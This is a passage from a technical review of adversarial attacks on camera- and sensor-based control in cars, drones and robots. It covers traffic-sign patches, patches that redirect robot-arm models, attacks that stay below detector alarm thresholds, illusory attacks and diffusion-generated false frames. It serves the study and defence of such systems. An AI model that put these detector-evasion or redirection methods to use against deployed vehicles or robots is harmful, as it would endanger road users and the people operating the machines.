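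Attackers also struggle to produce exactly the error they want, because weather, distance and unknown software interfere. Sustaining the error is even harder, and in one study of trajectory prediction, doing so for six frames was much more difficult than causing the error in one. Real driving software also includes ordinary processing steps that research prototypes leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other vehicles before making predictions, skips prediction for objects that are moving too slowly, and uses its vulnerable neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Errors with an indirect effect, such as a misread sign, cause harm only in certain traffic situations.

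The graphs rest on expert judgement. Fifteen specialists who reviewed a sample rated them highly for correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represented uncertainty. More importantly, both Zhang, Luo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving. In 2023 Xu and colleagues justified this by saying that such systems were not ready for commercial use, but Tesla's cars now rely on one. An end-to-end network has no separate tracker to turn scattered false detections into a path, and it may have no outlier test between the camera and the steering. We can't infer from these reviews whether such a network is easier or harder to mislead. Jung and colleagues' drone falls in between, since it uses a conventional estimator for position and a single network for everything after that.

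### Which errors a bound could describe

Some of these attacks would fit a norm bound if researchers chose its size, shape and time course to suit the sensor. The satellite errors that Apollo's other sensors kept below 50 centimetres fit an ordinary ball, provided that its radius is in metres and it covers only the position. A drift needs a limit on speed in place of a limit on size:

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ r

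δₜ is the position error at update t, and r is 5 centimetres in the drifting-signal example. The total error may grow for as long as the attack continues. This constraint does not fit the original SA-MDP, because the permitted observations depend on the previous error as well as the current state. If the previous error becomes part of the state, the adversary's problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. Shi and colleagues already limited both the size and the rate of change of ANYmal's orientation error.

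| False signal | Error it causes | Limit that would describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite drift, no other position sensor | Starts near zero and keeps growing | Change per update, for position only |
| Satellite drift, corrected by other sensors | Usually below 50 cm, occasionally several metres | A ball in metres for the usual case only |
| Sound on a gyroscope | Swings, or builds up if lopsided | Size of each error and of its running total |
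| Camera blur | Small in plain areas, large at edges | Length and direction of the blur |
| Light in a camera | Any brightness in part of the image | Size and place of the affected area |
| False or missing lidar points | Points appear or vanish within an arc | Number and place of the affected beams |

The last two rows keep little of the original idea, because they limit where the attacker can act but not how much each reading changes there. The takeover that Shen and colleagues found does not fit any fixed set of errors, because the errors the filter accepts depend on its current confidence and on how far the attack has already shifted its estimate.

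As with delays and dropouts, making ε larger would not solve the problem. An ε of 30 metres would cover a minute of the drift, but it would also allow the position to jump 30 metres between updates, which a working outlier test would reject. Drift also quickly exhausts the whole-run budget in the certificates of Kumar and colleagues. A minute of drift at 5 centimetres per update would use about 425 metres of that budget, so a useful guarantee would require adding hundreds of metres of random noise to the drone's position.

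## Whether printed patterns and objects change what vehicles and robots do

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern to a road sign or puts it on a table changes the scene without tampering with the sensor or its data, and the camera records the pattern correctly. Sceptics of the norm bound expect attackers to prefer such changes. But many experiments with printed patterns measure only whether an object detector makes a mistake, not whether the car or robot then behaves differently.

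### How a patch differs from a bounded perturbation

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, express the effect of a patch as a formula. If o is the camera image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the policy receives an altered image o′:

o′ = (1 − M) ⊙ o + M ⊙ p, where p may take any values from 0 to 1

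The mask M equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Unlike a bounded perturbation, a patch replaces some pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. As with light shone into a camera, any ℓ∞ budget large enough to include such changes would be too large to be useful.

A small patch can be enough to make a robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attacked OpenVLA, an open-source model that controls robot arms, in simulation and with full access to the model. Patches that covered at most 1% of the image had a modest effect. At 2%, about 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in OpenVLA's input, the robot failed 77% of its tasks. At 5%, it failed 99%.

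In the formula, the patch always occupies the same pixels. A real one grows as the camera approaches, tilts as the camera moves and changes colour with the light, and nobody can reprint it for every frame. Attackers therefore look for the pattern that does the most harm on average over many random changes t in size, angle and brightness:

maximise over p: E[ harm( t(p) ) ]

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, used this method to make altered speed-limit signs. They had no access to the car's sign reader, so they designed about 1,500 signs against their own classifiers. They displayed the signs on a television screen, captured them with a camera at various angles and distances, and kept those that fooled a separate classifier. They then picked the best by hand, printed them and set them up around a test track. About 40% of the printed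 signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. That rate is high for an attack without access to the target system, but it comes from one car and heavily selected signs.

### Traffic signs and production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling US brands. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 miles an hour towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs altered with patches meant to hide them from the car.

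The researchers reproduced three published attacks and designed each against two public detectors. Only one of the cars could read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The attack worked in all three runs for 2 of these combinations and never worked for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacker had no access to.

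The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. Two of the six patches tried on that car's stop-sign reader worked, so an attacker who could rent the same model might test several and keep the best. Three failed runs rule out only success rates above about 63%, but the 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general.

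Part of the explanation may lie in how the cars store signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Their software stores a detected sign and its location until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, a patch must work at every moment when the system could register the sign, whereas a fake sign needs to register only once. If a patch hides the sign with probability h at each of m independent moments, and a fake sign registers with probability a at each, then

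chance that the sign stays hidden = hᵐ

chance that the fake sign registers = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 moments, and the moments are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout only about 12% of the time. Under the same conditions, a fake sign with a 10% chance of registering at each moment succeeds about 88% of the time, because it needs to register only once.

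These results depend heavily on m. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds, so assuming 20 separate moments means assuming that the system can register a sign in about a ninth of a second. If it needed a full second, there would be only about two moments, and the same patch would hide the sign 79% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that one second is enough but did not measure the minimum, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. When they applied this calculation to the three attacks, using six detectors that the attacker had no access to, success fell from 39.1% averaged over frames to 12.6% for the whole approach. However, the moments are unlikely to be fully independent, because a patch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, which improves its chances of hiding the sign for the whole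 approach.

Sign memory cannot explain all the failures. The one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign reader, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. The patches may have suited the public detectors better than the ones in the cars. The tests on cars also covered only attacks that hide signs, although memory makes it easier for attacks with fake signs to succeed. In the calculation for the six detectors, one research group's fake sign succeeded 64.2% of the time and its hiding attack 12.4%.

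### From a missed sign to a missed stop

The tests on production cars recorded what the sign reader displayed, not whether the car braked. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, had already studied braking in simulation. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each of four detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at those rates. The car also had an object tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers for speed and steering.

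Five combinations of attack and detector made the detector miss the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average. The car stopped properly for an unaltered sign at speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour, and none of the combinations made it run the stop line at those speeds.

The patches worked mainly at long range, where the sign is small in the image and the car does not yet need to brake. At 35 miles an hour, a car that brakes hard needs about 20 metres to stop. Between 20 and 25 metres, one patch made its target detector, YOLO v5, miss the sign in only 11.8% of frames. A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row. If it drops the sign after six misses, and the misses are independent, the chance of this happening in any given run of six frames is about 3 in a million.

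Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, optimising the patch for the range between the point where the detector first sees the sign and the point where the car must brake. They also changed the weight given to each apparent size of the sign. Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally, but a distant sign grows slowly, so a car moving at constant speed sees it at small sizes for much longer than at large ones. The number of frames in which the sign appears at size s is proportional to 1/s².

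With the redesigned patch, the same detector missed the sign in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, which raises the chance of six misses in a row to about 66%. The car ran the stop line in all ten runs at 35 miles an hour. Across the detectors and speeds tested, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. At 25 miles an hour the patch had to fool the detector at closer range, and against YOLO v5 it caused a violation in only one run in ten, even after a further adjustment.

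The tracker had therefore protected the car only from patches that did not work at the right distance. Even the zero rate for the older patches depended on hard braking. If the car brakes at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 miles an hour. At that range the older patch still hid the sign, and the car ran the line in up to half the runs. The driving software protected pedestrians even less. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors caused collisions in about 47% of runs as published and in 82% after it was redesigned.

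These simulations gave the attacker an important advantage, because each patch was designed with full knowledge of the target detector. But they may also have favoured the car by dropping detections at random. Real misses probably come in clusters, which would make the tracker lose the sign more often.

### Robots that act directly on camera images

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arm and gripper, without a separate detector or tracker. OpenVLA, for example, chooses each action from only the current image and the instruction. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, so attacks on them, as with the telesurgery experiments, give only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

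Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put a printed square 18 centimetres wide in view of a camera above a real robot arm. Their attacker sees only the start of a run and must design one fixed patch for the rest of it. The attacker also uses the model's attention maps, which show which parts of the image the model associates with each word of the instruction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a textured ball 6 centimetres across to attack a two-armed robot. They designed the texture in simulation, using only the actions that two models, Pi0 and RDT, produced.

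In the third experiment, Ye and colleagues tried to make the robot carry out the attacker's task, not just fail, while the user's instruction stayed the same. Earlier attacks had tried to make the model copy a recorded run of the attacker's task, but once a patch changes the robot's movements, the robot reaches positions that the recording does not cover. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the robot repeatedly with the current patch and updated the patch for the positions the robot reached.

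| Experiment on a real robot | Task | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed square (Wang, Han and colleagues) | Put a bottle into a pot | Model internals, start of the run | Success fell from 72% to 12% |
| Same square design method | Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | Same | Success fell from 58% to 8% |
| Textured ball (Yang and colleagues) | Five tasks, Pi0 | Model's outputs | Average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% |
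| Same ball | Five tasks, RDT | Model's outputs | Average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% |
| Printed patch (Ye and colleagues) | Pick up the object the user named | Full | Robot picked up the attacker's choice in 8 of 15 trials |

The results for the printed square come from 50 trials per condition, so chance cannot explain them. The redirection result is less certain, because an older attack succeeded in 4 of 15 trials and the improvement to 8 could be luck with so few trials. Han and colleagues also showed a printed patch freezing a real robot arm as it moved a slice of bread. The arm resumed when they removed the patch and froze again when they put it back, but they did not report a success rate for this demonstration.

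Neither the printed square nor the ball was tested on the real robot against a control, such as an ordinary picture or a plain ball of the same size. In simulations by Han and colleagues, an ordinary patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. In the simulations in *VLAGuard* (2026), a random patch raised it from 23.2% to 49.5%, although optimised patches raised it to 100%. Some of the harm on the real arms may therefore have come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

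In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared random and optimised patches on five robot policies in simulation. They designed the optimised patch using one policy, FastWAM, and placed it unchanged under an object the robot had to handle. Each figure below is the average success rate over 400 runs.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
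| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The random patch accounts for more than half of the fall in success for FastWAM, but only about a ninth for LaWAM. So the optimised pattern matters a great deal for some policies, including ones the attacker never had access to. These attacks transferred to unfamiliar policies far better than the traffic-sign patches did to production cars.

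The patch's placement mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same patch to other parts of the table, LaWAM succeeded in 81% to 91% of runs. When they put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the five policies together completed only 7 of 300 runs. In about 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so an attacker can choose which part of the task fails by choosing where to put the patch.

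Access is a smaller obstacle than it was for the cars, because many robot models are public. The black-box attack by Han and colleagues used up to 204,800 queries per patch, far more than an online service is likely to allow, but anyone with a copy of the model can run them privately. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) needed even less access. It designed patches on the public vision-language model from which OpenVLA was built, without using OpenVLA, and they cut OpenVLA's average success rate in simulation to about 35%. A company that keeps its robot's policy secret may still be vulnerable to such patches if it built the policy from a public model.

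### Whether end-to-end control removes the filtering

The cars had trackers and sign memory and the robots did not, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that this is why the cars resisted patches and the robots failed. The attacks on the production cars had to work without access to the cars' software, whereas the attacks on the real arms used the target models or their outputs. The printed square stayed at nearly the same distance and angle from the overhead camera throughout the task, while a sign appears at many sizes during the few seconds a car takes to approach it. Picking up a bottle also takes a long series of accurate movements, and the arm failed more than a quarter of the time even without an attack.

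Trackers mainly remove brief errors. A patch on a table stays in view for most of the task, so its effect may last too long for a tracker to remove, as with the redesigned stop signs. Simple image filtering also does little to prevent failures. In simulation, the patches of Wang, Han and colleagues caused failure in 81% of runs on average, and in 79% to 80% after compression or blurring.

End-to-end control has some protection because a robot that takes a new image after each movement can correct a small mistake. Wang, Han and colleagues found their attack less effective on short, tightly constrained movements and attributed this to such corrections. However, a model that acts only on the current image keeps no record of earlier ones. If a patch hides the bottle, the model doesn't retain the bottle's last known position, whereas a tracker would.

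Checking the camera against another sensor is more promising than smoothing the camera's images. According to *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), some patches make the model respond as though a second robot were at the patch's location. The proposed defence compares the robot's appearance in the camera image with the position reported by its joint sensors. A printed pattern cannot falsify the joint readings, so the comparison gives the robot some of the protection that a car gets from combining a camera with lidar. It might miss a patch that hides the bottle without affecting the image of the robot.

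Waymo's check on each proposed trajectory could similarly stop a planned collision, if the check does not depend on the perception error that caused it. The same kind of check would not stop a robot arm from moving safely towards the wrong object. Measuring how much protection these extra stages give would require attacking a modular and an end-to-end system on the same task, with the same access and equally well-designed patches, which none of these experiments did.

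### What tests on deployed products would need to show

The study of production cars is the best evidence about products, but it tested one function at walking pace in bright afternoon light. It measured what the cars displayed, and drivers of many such cars still decide when to brake. A car that drives itself may also use a map, lidar or the behaviour of other traffic to recognise a junction. Closed-loop tests at normal speeds are therefore needed to find out whether a hidden sign makes such a car drive through the junction without stopping. Fake signs need the same tests, since sign memory should make them more effective.

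The physical evidence for robots comes from research arms running research models, not from products at customer sites. It also has little bearing on walking, because a policy that receives only joint angles, body tilt and speed has no image for a patch to alter. A patch might still mislead the navigation software that directs the robot. The most relevant targets would be products whose policies use camera images and were trained partly by reinforcement learning, such as the driving systems of Tesla and Waymo. A useful test would compare an optimised patch with an ordinary one of the same size, and count wrong turns, missed stops and collisions instead of detector errors.

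## Whether an attacker would keep the changes small

An attacker who can slightly change every number in an observation can usually replace those numbers altogether, because nothing in the data path enforces the budget ε. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) therefore doubt that an attacker with such access would keep to small, bounded changes. They point out that in control theory, attacks designed to escape detection tend to grow over time.

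Keeping the changes small does not guarantee concealment, though concealment is the usual reason given for expecting an attacker to do so. Tekgul and colleagues restrict their attacker to a small norm so that neither an anomaly detector nor a person will notice, and they rule out swapping one video frame for another as too easy to detect. Yet their own detector, which monitors the policy's actions instead of the pixels it receives, caught every perturbation they had designed.

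Concealment also helps an attacker only if someone could otherwise respond in time. An intruder who needs a robot to misstep once may have done the damage before anyone can respond to an alarm. An intruder who wants to wear out machinery over several weeks has more reason to hide, because operators could stop an obvious attack after the first part breaks. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) cites the Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems, as a case of this kind.

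### The bound that a detector imposes

Control engineers originally built anomaly detectors to find faults. Most work like the outlier test on satellite readings. The detector compares each reading with the state estimator's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold τ. The accepted readings again form a ball around the prediction rather than the true value, and how far the prediction can drift from the true value depends on the machine.

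Suppose the sensor measures an angle, τ is 0.3°, and the intruder keeps every reading exactly 0.3° above the prediction. The estimator corrects its estimate by a fraction L of each residual. The error e in the estimate then follows

eₖ₊₁ = F·eₖ + L·τ

where F describes how the angle behaves if nobody controls it. If L is 0.5, each step adds 0.15° of error, but the total depends heavily on F.

| Behaviour of the angle without control | F | Error after 20 steps | Error after 50 steps |
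|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to rest, like a hanging weight | 0.9 | 1.3° | 1.5° |
| Stays where it is, like a vehicle's heading | 1.0 | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Runs away, like an upright pole | 1.1 | 8.6° | More than 90° |

The detector accepts every reading in all three cases. For the hanging weight, no reading is more than 1.8° from the truth, so a ball around the true angle describes the attack, although its radius is six times the threshold. For the heading and the pole, no fixed radius is large enough. An alarm that sounds whenever the reported angle exceeds 5° would not catch the attack on the pole either, because the controller keeps the estimated angle near upright, and the reported angle stays there too while the real pole falls.

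Random noise sometimes pushes the residual above any useful threshold, so a working detector raises occasional false alarms. If an attack keeps every residual below the threshold, the false alarms stop, and an operator might notice. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also analyse a "hidden" attack that crosses the threshold exactly as often as noise would. On those few steps the detector doesn't limit the size of the residual, so in principle the attacker can push the system any distance. They assume an attacker who knows the whole control system and can read and change every sensor, and they compare this assumption to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake.

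Defenders can tighten the limit by giving the detector a memory. A common method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total

Sₖ = max( 0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b )

where r is the residual and b a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. With an allowance of 0.1°, the intruder can no longer hold the residual at 0.3° for long. A sustained residual of 0.1° would make the heading drift only a third as fast. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that the residuals vary as noise should, which stops an intruder from keeping them all on one side. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates how far a hidden attacker can push a system and redesigns the detector to reduce that distance. The attacker's budget is thus partly the defender's choice.

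### Attacks that imitate normal operation

An attacker who knows how the machine moves can do better than stay just below a detector's alarm threshold. Khazraei and colleagues ask when an attack can evade every possible detector. They call an attack stealthy if no detector would raise an alarm much more often during the attack than without it.

Khazraei and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses a small offset s and lets it grow according to the machine's physics. If the true state is x, the attacker shows the controller the images and readings that belong to x − s. The controller steers this false state to its target as usual, which leaves the real machine off target by s. To a detector, the data look like an ordinary run that began from a slightly different position. They prove that a controller that corrects errors quickly makes the attack harder to detect, because the initial difference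 soon fades. An unstable machine, such as an upright pendulum, also reaches an unsafe state sooner.

They tested this in simulation on two policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. One kept a car in its lane at 25 metres per second, using a camera image and the measured heading. The attack began with a sideways offset of 1 millimetre and a heading error of 0.001 radians. In their simplified model of the car, the offset grows by 2.5 centimetres a second, to about 75 centimetres after half a minute. Over 1,000 runs, two detectors raised alarms no more often than before the attack. The other policy balanced a pendulum, and the attack drove the pendulum into an unsafe position.

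The attacker made the false lane images by shifting the real ones sideways and altered the heading to match. This requires control of both sensors and a good model of the vehicle. The attack in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) likewise alters a drone's images and sensor readings together, to draw the drone away from the vehicle it is following.

### Keeping the whole run plausible

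Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turn this kind of concealment into an alternative to the norm bound. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything the policy observes and does in a normal run, and let P_ν be the same distribution under an adversary ν. An illusory attack solves

minimise the policy's expected return subject to KL(P₀ ‖ P_ν) ≤ c

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart. If c is zero, a detector that sees only the policy's observations and actions can do no better than guess.

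A one-step example shows what this limit rules out. An agent starts in state A one time in three and otherwise in state B, and must choose the action that suits the state. An adversary that always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent now sees A two times in three, which reveals the attack over many runs. To stay hidden, the adversary can lie whenever the state is A but only half the time when it is B. The agent then sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of runs, the same as without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6 (the two states carry different rewards), so concealment reduces the damage by only a sixth. A norm bound cannot distinguish the two attacks, because every false report in both changes the observation by the same amount.

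Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks whose observations are short sensor vectors. They compared these attacks with ones based on the SA-MDP, using a detector that raised a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs. Both kinds of attack had the same budget of 0.05, which here limits the Euclidean length of the change to the scaled vector.

| Task | Return without attack | Return under SA-MDP attack | Runs detected | Return under illusory attack | Runs detected |
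|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 81% | 13 | 1.5% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −797 | 76% | −524 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | 144 | 87% | 209 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,571 | 100% | −181 | 0% |

Keeping the changes small did not hide the SA-MDP attacks, because successive readings were inconsistent with the physics. The illusory attacks did 55% to 99% as much damage as the SA-MDP attacks and set off fewer alarms than normal runs did.

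Franzmeyer and colleagues also built attacks with c equal to zero and effectively no limit on the size of the changes. The adversary shows the policy a mirror image of its starting position, then simulates the rest of the run from there, so the policy's actions appear to work. This reduced HalfCheetah's return to 6 but Hopper's only to 679, so an attacker who wants perfect concealment may have to give up most of the damage.

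People were no better than the detector at spotting illusory attacks. Ten students watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those that looked different from normal. The attacks used a larger budget of 0.2. The students marked 81% of the clips under SA-MDP attack, 32% of those under illusory attack and 34% of those with no attack. The sample is small, and some clips lasted only 10 frames. The adversary needed an accurate model of the environment, which is easier to obtain for a simulator than for a robot on rough ground.

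### Changing what an image shows

Camera images are harder to falsify consistently, because thousands of pixels have to fit with each other and with earlier frames. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SHIFT that does so using a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise. The model learns to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, it is steered towards images that will make the policy choose an action that is bad for the true situation. A second network, trained on normal frames, helps keep the images realistic.

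SHIFT has two versions. If a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, both lead the policy to drive on. SHIFT-O keeps the image consistent with the true history but removes the pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the car seems to have passed the crossing.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the AirSim driving simulator. They attacked an undefended policy and five defended ones. Three of the defences train the policy to resist perturbations, including SA-DQN, which uses the penalty Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use diffusion models to recover the true image from the false one. The table gives average rewards for two of the defences when SHIFT attacks every frame.

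| Environment | Undefended policy, no attack | SA-DQN, SHIFT-O | SA-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −20.8 | −14 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 22 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 480 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 | −337 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, was the hardest to attack, but even there the rewards were 35% to 44% below the undefended policy's normal score. Norm-bounded attacks did much less harm to the diffusion-based defences. On Freeway, DP-DQN still scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under these attacks, even when they could change each pixel by 15 brightness levels. SHIFT-O reduced its score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. When SHIFT deletes a pedestrian, there is no noise for a diffusion model to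 remove. Sun and colleagues explain that bounded noise, by contrast, leaves the cars and pedestrians where they are, so the model can remove it and recover the scene.

When Sun and colleagues limited the attack to a quarter of the frames, SHIFT-O became much weaker. The DMBP policy then scored 65.4 in Doom, close to the undefended policy's normal score. SHIFT-I still reduced the score to −256, but the comparison favors SHIFT-I because it keeps showing frames from its imagined run between attacks, so the policy never sees the true scene.

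The attacker in SHIFT must know the policy and its defences, have a clean copy of the environment for training, see the true state in real time and be able to replace the whole image. Generating one frame took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, roughly twelve times the interval between Atari frames. SHIFT shows what an attacker with this much access could do to an image-based policy, but it isn't evidence that such attackers exist.

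### Three properties that attacks on images trade against each other

Sun and colleagues argue that an attack on images can have at most two of three properties: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the frames the policy has already seen, and staying close to the true scene. Small norm-bounded perturbations have the last two but leave the meaning unchanged. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and leaves most of the scene accurate, but its changes do not fit the earlier frames, as when a pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and fits the earlier frames, but comparing its images with the true scene would reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues observed this trade-off in existing attacks but did not prove it, and they leave open whether a better attack could combine all three properties.

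The trade-off implies that the best concealment depends on what the defender can check. A second camera that the attacker cannot reach would expose SHIFT-I, while a detector that tracks objects over time should catch SHIFT-O. The experiments used simpler detectors, which measured how much consecutive frames of Freeway differed, and neither version of SHIFT triggered them.

In the same tests, the ℓ∞ norm predicted detection poorly. Of three norm-bounded attacks with a budget of one brightness level, two escaped both detectors and one triggered both. SHIFT-O deletes or moves objects, which must change some pixels by far more than one level. Yet on a standard measure of visual similarity, its frames were slightly closer to the true ones than frames with a one-level perturbation (0.9990 against 0.9972).

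*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) gives more direct evidence that history matters. It attacks LeWorldModel, which plans by predicting the consequences of its actions, with false images that show a block 17 pixels from its true position. A single false frame in a normal sequence triggered the system's prediction-error detector in every clip. When all the frames followed a consistent false path, the detector caught only 42% to 59% of clips, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

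### When a norm ball is still a fair approximation

Fear of detection can therefore justify a limit on the attacker, but the limit should be based on the detector and the history of readings. Many researchers still measure concealment by the size of the change. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) treats a smaller ℓ∞ distance as stealthier, although it also tests whether a detector flags the victim's unusual actions. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares individual images and runs its detectors on single states, so its tests cannot show whether a sequence makes sense. *CIVA* (2026) includes a version of the illusory attack that penalises departures from a predicted frame, but it still confines every change to a norm ball.

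The ball is a reasonable substitute if the detector's prediction stays close to the truth. If the prediction is never wrong by more than ρ, then every accepted reading satisfies

|ŷ − y| ≤ τ + ρ

where ŷ is the accepted reading and y the correct one. The intruder really is confined to a ball of radius τ + ρ around the truth. This happens when the quantity settles by itself, like the hanging weight, or when a sensor beyond the intruder's reach keeps correcting the estimate. It also holds for a short attack, before errors have had time to build up.

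A norm ball suits short sensor vectors better than images. A larger error in a joint angle is a larger error about the robot's posture, but a large change to a few pixels may mean nothing or may hide a pedestrian. Franzmeyer and colleagues' results support using the ball as a rough test for sensor vectors, since attacks that also had to look plausible did most of the damage of attacks limited only by the ball. The ball can still exaggerate the danger, as it did for HalfCheetah, because it includes sequences of readings that a detector would catch.

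An engineer who wants a more accurate test can run the attack against the robot's actual detector and penalise the adversary for every alarm. If a robot has no detector and nobody watches its data, an intruder doesn't need to keep the changes small to avoid discovery.

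## What training against bounded perturbations gains and costs elsewhere

Training a policy against bounded perturbations could be worthwhile even if no attacker stayed within the perturbation bound. It might prepare the policy for glare, dirty lenses and spoofed signals, which a norm ball describes badly, but it would have to do so without making the policy much worse at its normal task.

The penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 raised return on the Humanoid task by about a quarter even without an attack, perhaps because smoother behaviour helps a body keep its balance. But this improvement does not show how well a policy copes with changes outside the bound used in training.

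### Brightness, blur and rotation in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested such changes on Atari games. Instead of computing a new perturbation for each frame, Korkmaz altered every frame in the same simple way, for instance by brightening, blurring or rotating it. An attacker needs no knowledge of the policy to do this, and a loose mounting or a change in the weather could do much the same to a camera. Korkmaz measured the harm as a share of the greatest possible loss:

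harm = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

Small rotations of the picture sharply lowered the scores of ordinary policies. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a 3° rotation cut the score to −20.6. In BankHeist, a 1.4° rotation left the policy with 2 points, compared with 15 under an attack computed from its own parameters. The rotated Pong frames were also closer to the originals than the attacked frames were, on a measure that approximates human judgement of similarity (a distance of 0.10 against 0.61).

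Korkmaz then made the same changes to the observations of two kinds of adversarially trained policy. SA-DDQN uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty. RADIAL, a related method, calculates how much the policy's rating of each action can change as the observation varies within the box, and penalises overlaps between these ranges that could change the policy's choice. The table shows the harm to each policy, and where a row has two sizes, the first is for BankHeist and the second for Pong.

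| Change to every frame | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast × 1.2 or 1.7, brightness + 40 levels | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur over 5 × 5 or 3 × 3 pixels | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation by 1.4° or 3° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift by one to two pixels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
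| Slight change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

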